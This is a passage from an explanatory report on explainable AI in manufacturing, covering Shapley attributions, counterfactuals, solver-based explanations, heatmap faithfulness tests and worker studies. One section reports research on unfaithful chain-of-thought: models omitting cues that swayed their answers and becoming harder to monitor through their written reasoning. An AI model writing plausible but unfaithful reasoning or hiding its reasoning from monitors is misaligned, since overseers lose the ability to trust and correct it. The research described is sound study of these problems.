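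- vibration gets (7 + 17) / 2 = 12 points
- temperature gets (13 + 3) / 2 = 8 points

and the two add up to the full 20. The operator sees two bars, labelled +12 and +8. With more inputs the software needs the model's prediction for every combination of them, which for 20 sensors means over a million, so in practice it usually estimates the values from a sample.

The bars don't measure the benefit of a repair. Bringing vibration back to normal would cut the risk from 25% to 8%, a drop of 17 points, and fixing the temperature instead would cut it by 13. Ten of the 20 points appear only when both readings are high, and the Shapley calculation splits those ten equally between them. The bars also depend on the baseline. If the baseline were a machine that always runs hot, vibration would get all 17 points of the rise from 8% to 25%.

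The calculation also needs predictions for situations that may hardly ever occur. If friction causes both the vibration and the heat, the plant has few records of one without the other, and the 12% in the second row is mostly guesswork. The calculation also assigns credit to readings rather than physical causes, so a false vibration signal from a loose sensor cable would receive the same 12 points.

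### The smallest change that flips the result

Suppose the plant sets aside every part with a risk above 10%. A *counterfactual* explanation states a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. The software searches for the input x′ closest to the actual input x that falls on the other side of the limit:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to risk(x′) ≤ 10%

With normal vibration the part's risk would be 8%, and with normal temperature it would still be 12%. The operator therefore reads, "With normal vibration, this part would have passed." This is often more useful than the bars, which show 8 points for temperature even though normal temperature alone would not have made the part pass.

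Someone has to define "closest", for example by deciding whether one unit of vibration counts as much as five degrees, and that choice can determine which reason the operator sees. The search may also suggest a change that nobody can make, such as a newer machine. With photos, the smallest change that flips the verdict can be a scatter of pixels altered too slightly for a person to notice. Still, the great advantage of a counterfactual is that anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the changed values and seeing whether the result flips.

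### Why job 14 comes before job 9

Workers usually ask a scheduling agent about a specific choice rather than why it picked one plan out of millions. For example, they ask why job 14 comes before job 9 when the parts for job 9 are already on the bench. A *contrastive* explanation answers by comparing the schedule with the alternative the worker had in mind.

If a solver, a program that searches for the best schedule under given rules, produced the plan, the software can turn a question about the plan into another rule. In *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025), the question "Why is activity 24 not completed before time 41?" becomes the rule that activity 24 must finish before time 41. The solver runs again with this rule, and the difference between the two results is the answer.

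Suppose a bench opens at 8:00 and has three jobs. Job 14 takes one hour and is due at 10:00. Job 22 takes one hour, job 9 takes two, and both are due at noon.

| Order | Job 14 ends | Job 22 ends | Job 9 ends | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 22, 9 (the agent's schedule) | 9:00 | 10:00 | 12:00 | None |
| 9, 22, 14 (the two jobs swapped) | 12:00 | 11:00 | 10:00 | 2 hours |
| 9, 14, 22 (solved again with 9 before 14) | 11:00 | 12:00 | 10:00 | 1 hour |

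The assembler reads, "If job 9 went first, job 14 would finish an hour late." To calculate that delay, the software has to solve the scheduling problem again. Swapping the two jobs without doing so would leave job 22 badly placed and double the delay, making her request look worse than it is.

*Why Not?* (2026), about planning imaging missions, adds a list of the limits that the chosen plan hits exactly. On a factory floor, one such limit might be a fixture in use all morning.

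When the worker's alternative is impossible, the software can look for a smallest set of rules that clash, so that the planner knows which rule to relax. *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) describes this for assigning people to tasks. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) turns the solver's proof into steps that a person can follow. In its small example, tasks a and c share a machine and take 3 and 4 units of time. Task b has to wait for a, task d has to wait for c, and no task may start later than time 6. So a must start by time 3 and c by time 2. If a goes first, c can't start before 3, and if c goes first, a can't start before 4. Either way one task starts too late, so no valid schedule exists.

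Such an answer is only as accurate as the solver's model of the plant. If the model leaves out fatigue, a job predicted to finish an hour late may finish two hours late on a hot afternoon. Solvers also have to stop before finding the best schedule when the problem is large, so the worker's alternative may turn out better than the official one. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (2018) describes explanations that show when moving a job to another machine would improve the schedule.

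The method fails if a learned model picked the order. Solving the problem again may show that putting job 14 first was sensible, but the learned model never made that comparison, so the answer justifies the choice without explaining how the model reached it.

### Sentences with a manual page attached

A maintenance technician types "Spindle 3 is noisy, what should I do?" The assistant's software searches the plant's manuals for the passages closest in meaning to the question. It gives the language model these passages, the question and perhaps some sensor readings. The technician then sees a short paragraph that ends with a page number, such as "Replace the front bearing, because the noise rises with speed (manual, p. 112)."

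This rationale is the easiest to read, but it can go wrong in several ways. The search may return the page for an older version of the spindle, or the right page may not support the sentence that cites it. The model may also have picked the bearing because noisy spindles usually appear alongside bad bearings in its training text, in which case it would have given the same advice whatever page was attached. The technician can use the page number to check the advice, but not to find out how the model arrived at it.

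An engineer can check whether an agent's answer depends on a manual by editing a test copy of the page. If the manual gives a tightening torque of 12 newton metres and the engineer changes it to 14, the agent's answer should also change to 14. If it stays at 12, the agent got the number from somewhere else.

### Convincing reasons and faithful ones

*Plausibility* is how convincing a reason is to its reader, while *faithfulness* is how well it matches what actually caused the output. A reason can have either quality without the other. Suppose most of the faulty boards in an inspection AI's training photos lay in the same scratched fixture, and the network learned to detect the scratch. A heatmap highlighting a dull solder joint would convince the assembler but mislead her. A heatmap highlighting the scratch would look absurd, but it would lead an engineer to the problem.

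Looking at the heatmap therefore doesn't test whether it is faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, says that a faithful explanation should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no other region. Researchers check this mainly by changing something and observing the result.

The commonest check removes what the explanation marked as important. In the *deletion* test, software blanks out the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, a few per cent at a time, and records the model's probability for its original answer:

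deletion score = ∫ P(f) df, for f from 0 to 1

P(f) is the probability after removing the top fraction f of the pixels. If the pixels ranked highest in the heatmap are the ones the model relied on, P drops quickly and the score is low. A probability that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the whole image scores 0.5, and one that does so over the first fifth of the pixels scores 0.1. The *insertion* test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good.

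Other tests change the model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* summarises work by Adebayo and others, who found that some methods' heatmaps could stay much the same after changes to the model's learned parameters, so those heatmaps depended little on what the model had learned. Hooker and others removed the pixels that a method ranked highest, retrained the network without them and measured how much accuracy it lost. Several methods did hardly better than a random ranking.

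The deletion test also has a weakness, because the software has to replace the missing pixels with something. A black square on a green circuit board looks out of place, and the score may drop for that reason.

### Heatmaps on wafers and product photos

Jia and colleagues ran these tests on industrial data. Their main set contains 172,950 labelled maps of silicon wafers, which show working and failed chips as coloured dots. The labels cover nine classes, eight for failure patterns such as a ring or a scratch and one for no pattern. The researchers trained four networks and gave each a heatmap method that suits its design. They used Grad-CAM for three networks and *attention rollout* for the fourth, ViT-Tiny. Attention rollout traces how the network passes information from each patch of the image to its output.

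| Network and its heatmap | Accuracy, averaged over the nine patterns | Deletion score | Deletion score with blurring | Deletion score of RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 90% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90% | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82% | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 80% | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

(The last two columns come from a single training run for each network.)

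The two most accurate networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, had the least faithful heatmaps. ResNet18's heatmaps were almost the same on every wafer, with a red blob in the upper left corner whatever the pattern of failures. The correlation between the heatmap and the position of the failed chips was 0.04 for ResNet18 and 0.02 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.32 for ViT-Tiny. A plant that chose the most accurate network and the most popular type of heatmap would have given its engineers almost no information.

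RISE did far better on all four networks, so the networks did respond to particular parts of the wafer and Grad-CAM failed to find them. The ranking of the networks also depends on how the test removes the important pixels. When the researchers blurred these pixels instead of setting them to zero, ViT-Tiny's advantage disappeared and ResNet18 ranked first. Setting pixels to zero seems fairer, because zero already represents the empty background of a wafer map, while blurring can leave traces of a cluster of failures.

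The results changed again on 200 photos of defective products, including metal nuts and transistors. Grad-CAM beat RISE on the three networks that used it. ViT-Tiny's heatmaps overlapped best with the true outlines of the defects but had the worst deletion score of the four networks' own methods, 0.77. They marked the defect while the network relied on something else. Jia and colleagues trained each network only once on these photos, so this part is exploratory, but there is no clearer case in the industrial evidence of an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

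They recommend that plants publish a faithfulness score next to every heatmap and state how they measured it. That seems right, because the ranking of methods changed with the data and with the filling, so a score measured on another plant's parts is of little use.

### What language models leave out

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes this text as an important part of the process that leads to the answer, but not a faithful explanation of the computation, although it looks like one. Similarly, a machinist needs her scribbled sums to get the result, but they leave out most of what she was thinking.

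To test whether a model's explanation leaves out something that mattered, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the cue evidently influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the cue. In a 2025 study by Chen and others, described in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so looking thorough is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

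Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and run, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the cue least often, in 39.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9%. A model's training affected this rate more than its size did. When the cue was someone else's opinion about the answer, the models mentioned it only 53.9% of the time.

The figures are rough, since three automatic methods of judging the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. All the questions were exam questions, and no one seems to have run such a test on maintenance advice. Even so, the rates differ so much between models that a plant can't assume a result for one model holds for another.

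Young also found, by counting keywords, that the chain of thought mentioned the cue in about 87.5% of cases and the answer that followed mentioned it in about 28.6%. A technician usually reads only the answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI gave its customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the text itself, and some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default. People on the shop floor therefore often cannot see the more informative text unless the plant runs an open model on its own computers.

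*Changing the input* gives a more direct check than a planted hint. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's behaviour changes accordingly when someone alters the factors presented as decisive in its written reasoning. If an assistant advises delaying a repair "because the bearing temperature is normal", an engineer can raise the temperature in the data and ask again. If the advice stays the same, the temperature didn't decide it.

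### Is the reasoning faithful when the model needs it?

The hint tests may make models' written reasoning look less faithful than it is. A model can follow a cue without any reasoning, so it doesn't need to write about the cue. But when it can't solve a problem in one step, it has to write out the intermediate results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful where the model needs it to perform well. It also cites work showing that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that reading the chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching only the model's actions.

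If this is right, the written reasoning is most trustworthy on the hardest questions and least trustworthy on routine ones, such as a familiar fault code, which make up most of what a technician asks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links trustworthiness to difficulty. It inserts errors into a model's reasoning and checks whether the rest follows from them. If it doesn't, the model was not relying on that reasoning.

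The set of questions that models find hard is shrinking, however. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning looks like. Both abilities make the text a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Models that were better at predicting text after their first stage of training were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and some changes to model design also improved this ability. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their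 reasoning as they grow more capable.

OpenAI's earlier work on control was more reassuring. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning text, such as writing it in lower case or avoiding certain words. None complied more than 15.4% of the time, and in one small open model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the rate more than tenfold. The newer study found that such training can also raise the rate, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training. For a factory, the bigger worry is that an agent can reason without writing its reasoning down. There is little reason to think that a maintenance assistant will hide its motives, but one that no longer needs the text will write a tidy paragraph that contributed little to its answer.

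Tests outside OpenAI show the same trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that targeted training made a model's reasoning text more informative and more faithful, though nobody knows yet whether the gains survive further training. Ordinary training may well work against them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that when developers reward final answers for looking good, the model may also learn to write reasoning that is plausible rather than faithful.

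### Reading a reason at the bench

The assembler doesn't need a faithful reason to decide about the board in her hand. If the AI flags a cold joint and she finds one, she is right to put the board aside, whatever triggered the flag. She needs faithful reasons to predict what the AI will do with later boards. If the scratched fixture triggered the flag, the AI will go on rejecting good boards from that fixture and may pass a cold joint in a new one, and its stated reasons won't help her foresee either error.

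She can catch some unfaithful reasons herself. If the red patch on the heatmap stays in the same corner all morning, it has nothing to do with the boards. ResNet18's heatmaps showed the same problem on the wafers. Most other checks need an engineer with access to the model, who can cover the marked joint in the photo, reset the vibration reading or edit the manual page, and see whether the output changes.

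How she words a question to a language model also matters. "It's the bearing again, isn't it?" is the kind of cue that changed the models' answers in Young's test, and in nearly half of those cases their reasoning never mentioned the cue. An open question avoids this. The model may also have relied on something its answer leaves out, such as last night's log entry, so she should not infer anything from an omission. The page number is the useful part of the answer, provided that she checks the page.

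For some questions the plant can avoid the problem. Young describes a method by Lyu and others in which a language model translates a question into a program or a set of logical rules and ordinary software then works out the answer, so the written steps are the ones that produced it. The method is well suited to questions like "why does job 14 come before job 9?" but doesn't work for open-ended ones, such as what a strange noise might be. The language model turns the question into a rule, the solver finds the hour's delay, and a fixed template can put that number into a sentence, so the model can't invent one. The template should also print the rule, "job 9 before job 14", so that the assembler can see whether the model translated her question correctly.

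## What explanations do to workers' decisions

An assembler who gets an inspection AI's score and a reason for it still has to decide what to do with the board. To find out whether the reason helps, researchers compare people who see only an AI's output with people who also see an explanation. Most of these experiments have found small differences, but an experiment at a Siemens factory found a large one.

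### Circuit boards at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from the summer of 2021, in which workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, judged photos of 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of them faulty. An AI gave every board a score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a fault and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. Some workers, chosen at random, saw only the score, while the others also saw a heatmap of where the board differed from a faultless one. Both groups had a photo of a faultless board for comparison and about ten seconds per image.

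All 56 available workers from one shift took part. The researchers left out six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The other 48 averaged 13.8 years of experience and made 9,600 judgements. In 2024 the researchers ran a similar experiment online with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of good boards a worker approves and the share of faulty boards she rejects. A worker who approved every board would be right about 86% of them but would score only 50%.

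| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Faults or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

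The heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) without slowing them down. The AI alone reached 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score did worse than the AI, whereas nearly three quarters of those with heatmaps did better.

The AI's results imply that it got only five of the 200 boards wrong, missing two faulty ones and flagging three good ones as faulty. The figures for how often workers overruled wrong outputs are therefore based on only five boards per worker. That works out to workers failing to overrule the AI in 4 of 130 judgements with heatmaps and 15 of 110 without.

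Most of the gain came from the 195 boards that the AI got right. Without heatmaps, a worker wrongly overruled the AI on about 13 of them, and with heatmaps on about three. On the five boards that the AI got wrong, heatmaps prevented only about half a mistake per worker. The AI dates from 2021, and a newer one would probably make fewer errors, leaving fewer for heatmaps to help workers catch. Heatmaps might well still keep workers from wrongly overruling the AI, because workers who see only a score can distrust a good AI too.

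With heatmaps, the radiologists followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The share of wrong outputs they overruled fell from 57.7% to 50.8%. This drop may be chance, because it rests on about five wrong outputs per person and the paper reports no significance test for it. But the pattern is what one would expect if the heatmaps had simply made the AI more persuasive.

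The Siemens study has other limits. Faults were more common than in normal work, and the researchers excluded 14% of the participants, although they report that the result held with them included. All the workers saw the same 200 boards and the same five AI errors, so the experiment is weak evidence of how heatmaps would work with other kinds of error.

### When the highlight is wrong

A heatmap can mark the wrong place even when the AI's verdict is right, as Grad-CAM often did on the wafers. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested how such errors affect inspectors. It reports two experiments set in an imaginary chocolate factory, each with thirty people from a university's participant pool. Participants had up to five seconds to look for a small fault in a photo of a mould holding 81 chocolate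 bars. In trials with an AI, a message beforehand gave its verdict, faulty or okay. In half of these trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was faulty.

The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. Its verdict and box were both correct for 70% of the moulds. The table shows the second experiment, which used only fractures, the hardest fault to see.

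| What the simulated AI did | Share of moulds | Errors with message only | Errors with message and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a real fault, with the box on it | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a real fault, with the box elsewhere | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault, so no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Passed a good mould, so no box | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Reported a fault in a good mould, with a box | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

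(The differences in the last three rows could easily be chance.)

Over all the moulds, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the time per mould from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. Misplaced boxes nearly doubled the error rate, even though the message about those moulds was correct. Participants evidently looked at the box, saw that the bar inside it was sound and concluded that the whole mould was sound. Eye tracking supports this reading. When the box was in the wrong place, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box, and looked at the real fault in 54% of cases instead of 75%.

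How much people searched varied gradually from person to person, and only a few hardly searched at all. So the problem was mostly that ordinary people searched a bit less, which is harder for a supervisor to spot than one careless inspector.

For faulty moulds that the AI catches, the boxes would do more harm than good only if over half of them were misplaced, because a correct box gains 30.8 points and a misplaced one loses 24.8. Suppose the heatmap is in the wrong place on three of the 18 faulty boards that the AI flags each shift at the electronics bench. At the error rates from the second experiment, the assembler would pass about six of the 18 without heatmaps and about two with them. But most of the faulty boards that still got through would have misplaced heatmaps. If the heatmap tends to go wrong on one type of fault, customers would repeatedly receive boards with that fault.

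The results may understate the harm from each misplaced highlight, because a factory's AI would make far fewer errors than this one and its inspectors would see far fewer faults. Earlier studies of visual cues, reviewed by Müller and colleagues, found that people rely more on reliable cues and so make more wrong decisions on the rare occasions when a cue is wrong.

Highlights may also influence decisions that have no single right answer, such as whether a slightly ugly chocolate bar is good enough to sell. In Müller and Knoll's experiment, reported in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, heatmaps had no overall effect on how many bars people discarded, but people discarded more bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer with small, conspicuous ones. This happened only when they relied on the heatmap without looking at the original photo, so a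 plant that uses heatmaps to judge cosmetic faults should make sure inspectors always see the original too.

### Teaching a cobot by asking it why

An explanation can also help a worker correct a machine. In *Transparent Interaction Based Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Bagheri, De Winter and Vanderborght (2022) had people teach a cobot to assemble nine parts, including plates, pegs and a shaft. The assembly has 16 ordering rules, such as that the square pegs go in before the separator. The researchers deleted five of them from the cobot's list, so it got stuck with parts left over. To help it finish, participants had to add missing rules, each time choosing from three suggestions, only one of which was correct.

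Participants could press a button to ask why the cobot had picked a part. For one group, it answered only "I am programmed to select this object". For the other, it listed the parts it considered possible at that point. After the base plate and square pegs, for example, these were the separator, a round peg and the shaft. Of the 21 people who got the lists, 18 taught the cobot without a mistake, compared with 9 of the 21 who got the fixed answer. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments.

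The lists probably helped because they revealed a gap in the cobot's knowledge. A participant who knows that the pegs go first can identify the missing rule when the separator is listed before the pegs are in place. The explanation was also faithful, because the cobot drew the lists from the same rules it used to choose its next part.

In this comparison, the explanations did not significantly change how much people trusted the cobot or how satisfied they were. Another 25 people, who saw both kinds of answer side by side, rated the lists higher on trust and satisfaction. That is weaker evidence, since almost anyone would prefer a real answer to an empty one when shown both. The first result suggests that an explanation can improve someone's work without raising trust, as the remotely operated robot's confidence signals did.

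Because of the pandemic, the researchers had to run the study online, with videos in place of a real cobot and participants recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They discarded 29 of the first 71 sessions for problems such as participants answering too quickly or never asking the cobot for a reason. The result therefore applies to people who pay attention and ask questions, which workers on a night shift may not do.

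### The average over many experiments

A single striking experiment may be a fluke, so researchers also pool results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. Participants chose between fixed options, such as whether a review was fake or genuine, and Haag measured how often they were right. To compare different tasks, Haag expressed each effect in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from person to person.

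| Comparison | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Same comparison, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Same comparison, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

An effect of 0.09 means that a typical person with explanations does better than about 54% of people who have the AI without explanations, where 50% would mean no effect. Most of the benefit over working alone came from the AI's answer itself.

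Haag rated each study's risk of bias using a standard checklist, with questions such as whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they reported all their results. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported bigger benefits. Without the four high-risk studies, the average effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The type of explanation made no detectable difference. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions (which here include heatmaps), 0.07 for explanations by similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but their ranges overlapped widely. Haag suggests that a type of explanation may suit one task and not another, so averages by type are not very informative.

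*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, also found that heatmaps sometimes improve performance but often have no effect or even do harm. Benefits were more common when people had to judge the AI, as the cobot's teachers did, than when they had to judge the image.

These averages leave out some of what a factory would care about. Haag counted only accuracy, so his averages would not reflect the 1.2 seconds per mould that the red boxes saved. He also excluded experiments in which each person worked both with and without explanations, which rules out the chocolate factory experiment.

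### Why the results differ

On Haag's scale, the gain was about 1.0 standard deviation for the Siemens workers and about 0.5 for the radiologists, both many times the average of 0.09.

Chance alone doesn't explain the difference. The Siemens study covered one factory and 48 workers, and small studies produce extreme results more often than large ones. But the lower end of its confidence interval is still a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the true effect may well be smaller than 1.0 but is unlikely to be as small as 0.09. Many newer experiments are too small to settle the question. For example, *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?* (Haslgrübler, 2025) used eye tracking to compare people with and without heatmaps, but had only ten participants, each making 20 decisions.

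Expertise doesn't explain much either. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with untrained people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the experienced workers' 7.7. The radiologists had as many years of experience as the factory workers and gained less. Müller and colleagues cite research on mammography in which cues improved the performance of weaker readers and worsened that of stronger ones, so a bad highlight may harm an expert's performance more.

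The quality of the AI explains more. When an AI is better than the people using it, anything that makes them follow it more will raise their scores, even an explanation with no real content. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes this objection to much of the research that reports benefits from explanations. It applies to most of the Siemens gain, since workers who followed the AI blindly would have scored 95.6%, just short of the heatmap group's 96.3%. But following the AI more often can't explain why workers with heatmaps also overruled more of its wrong outputs. It could explain all of the radiologists' results.

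Fok and Weld theorize that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. In their example, an AI says that a maze has a path to the exit, and a person who doubts it has to solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check it in seconds.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments that tested whether people with an AI and its explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. The combination did better in all five comparisons where the explanation let people check the AI's answer. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The table is suggestive, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations were checkable, and they already knew how the experiments had turned out.

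Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a better test because they varied how much effort it took to check the AI. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where solving by hand took much more effort, but not in easy ones. They also worked better when they were easier to follow, and people relied less on wrong answers when the pay for a correct answer was higher. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is largely a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

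The same reasoning applies at the electronics bench. Suppose the assembler takes eight seconds to inspect a whole board and two seconds to look at one marked joint. Suppose also that letting a faulty board through is as bad for the plant as losing 1,000 seconds of her time, and that scrapping a good one is as bad as losing 60.

- A pass is wrong for two boards in 933, so believing it costs her 2.1 seconds on average. This is less than the eight seconds it takes to inspect the board, so following the AI is sensible.
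- A flag is wrong for 49 boards in 67, so believing it costs 44 seconds on average. Checking is worth the time with or without a heatmap.

In this example a heatmap doesn't change what she should do, but it saves her up to six seconds on each of the 67 flagged boards, or nearly seven minutes a shift. It doesn't help her catch the two faulty boards that the AI passed, because it only highlights suspected faults.

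Checking an explanation can also be enough to confirm the AI's answer but not to refute it. A valid path proves that the maze has an exit, but an invalid one doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, a visible crack inside the red box proves that the chocolate is faulty, but if the bar inside the box is sound, one of the other 80 may still be faulty. The participants who passed moulds with misplaced boxes took a sound bar inside the box as proof that the whole mould was sound.

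The Siemens result fits this theory, because workers could compare the marked spot with the photo of a good board. A radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow on a lung still has the harder task of deciding whether it is a lesion. In hiring, there is even less to check. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on choosing job candidates, with 1,403 students and human-resources employees, in which explanations did not offset the harm done by wrong advice.

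Other results fit less well. Fok and Weld class image heatmaps as explanations that can't be checked, yet heatmaps helped at Siemens. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reports that visual explanations helped people decide which mushrooms were safe to pick, though a highlighted gill is weak evidence that a mushroom is edible. Fok and Weld say that checkability is a matter of degree and depends on the task and the person. That is reasonable, but it makes any result easy to explain afterwards. A plant can avoid this by testing the highlights with a few workers before it buys the system. If checking the highlighted spot isn't much faster than inspecting the whole part, or often leads to the wrong verdict, the highlights will probably not help.

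### Ways to reduce over-reliance

One remedy is to withhold the AI's verdict or its explanation until the worker has entered her own verdict, because an early explanation can anchor her judgement. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tested measures of this kind, such as a forced wait before the explanation appeared. People followed less of the AI's wrong advice but also less of its correct advice, so the gain largely cancelled out. They also performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a plant that lets workers choose the interface they prefer may end up with the one they perform worst with.

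Deciding first also takes time. At the five seconds per board that the Siemens workers needed, an assembler would spend 83 minutes of a 1,000-board shift on it. Doing it only for the 67 flagged boards would take less than six minutes. She could also inspect 50 of the AI's passes at random, which would take another four minutes but would find one of the two missed faults in only about one shift in ten. That is too rare to protect customers, but over several months the inspections would show whether the AI was getting worse.

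Another option is to show how uncertain the AI is. In the three experiments where people given uncheckable explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, they did equally well with just a confidence score, which is quicker to read than a paragraph. But the score has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the stated confidence of the language-model agents in the Princeton tests was often little use for this. The Siemens workers without heatmaps also had a score for every board, and they still overruled 13 correct outputs each. In medicine, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found both positive and negative effects from explanations and displays of uncertainty.

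The system can also explain only on request, which keeps the screen clear during the hundreds of boards that need no explanation, but then workers have to ask. Some participants in the cobot experiment never pressed the button, even though the study was about the answers, and workers who rely too much on an AI have the least reason to ask for an explanation. It may be better to show explanations automatically for flagged boards and on request for the rest.

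Designers can also change how the highlight looks. Müller and colleagues cite a study of X-ray images in which a full circle around a suspected tumour helped people find tumours inside it more than a dashed circle did, but made them miss more tumours outside it. A fainter mark gives up some of the benefit to reduce the harm. For the assembler's heatmap, the plant could instead require a quick look over the rest of the board whenever the marked joint turns out to be fine, because that is when people stopped too soon in the chocolate experiment. This would take her up to six more seconds on most of the 49 false alarms, or about five minutes a shift, which is most of the time that the heatmaps save.

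Higher pay for correct answers reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments. A tight quota presumably increases it, because time spent checking makes the quota harder to meet. A plant that pays by the number of boards discourages the checking that its heatmaps are meant to encourage.

Finally, a plant can let the AI make some decisions alone. Fok and Weld ask whether a human who mostly follows a far better AI provides any real oversight. For boards that the AI passes with a very high score, a person who glances at each one adds little, and the plant would learn more by carefully inspecting a small random sample.

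### Answers from a language-model assistant

When a technician asks a language model about a noisy spindle, whether she can check the answer depends on what comes with it. In experiments on Fok and Weld's list, people answering trivia and encyclopedia questions with an AI's help did better than they or the AI did alone when they got explanations they could verify, such as the relevant passage from a trusted source. The same was true in two experiments in which people could discuss the AI's reasons with it. People did no better when the AI only gave written reasons for an answer about a long document, presumably because they would have had to read the document to check the reasons.

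The participants in this study answered general questions, and their mistakes were much less serious than fitting the wrong bearing would be in a plant. Still, the results suggest that a maintenance assistant could easily be improved by quoting the relevant sentence from the manual as well as giving the page number, because a technician can read one sentence in seconds but needs minutes to fetch the manual. The quotation shows only that the manual recommends the repair, though, and the spindle in front of the technician may have a different fault.

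The assistant can help a worker check its explanation by suggesting a test whose result she can observe. If it says "Replace the front bearing, because the noise rises with speed", she can run the spindle at two speeds and listen. If the noise stays the same, the stated reason doesn't apply, whatever led the model to give it. If the noise rises, the bearing is more likely to be the cause but not certain, because other faults also get louder with speed. The assistant could then suggest a second test to separate the bearing from the next most likely cause, such as turning the spindle by hand to feel for roughness. Such tests take a few minutes, so they make sense before a repair that stops the machine for half a day but not before tightening a loose cover.

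## Measuring trust and appropriate reliance

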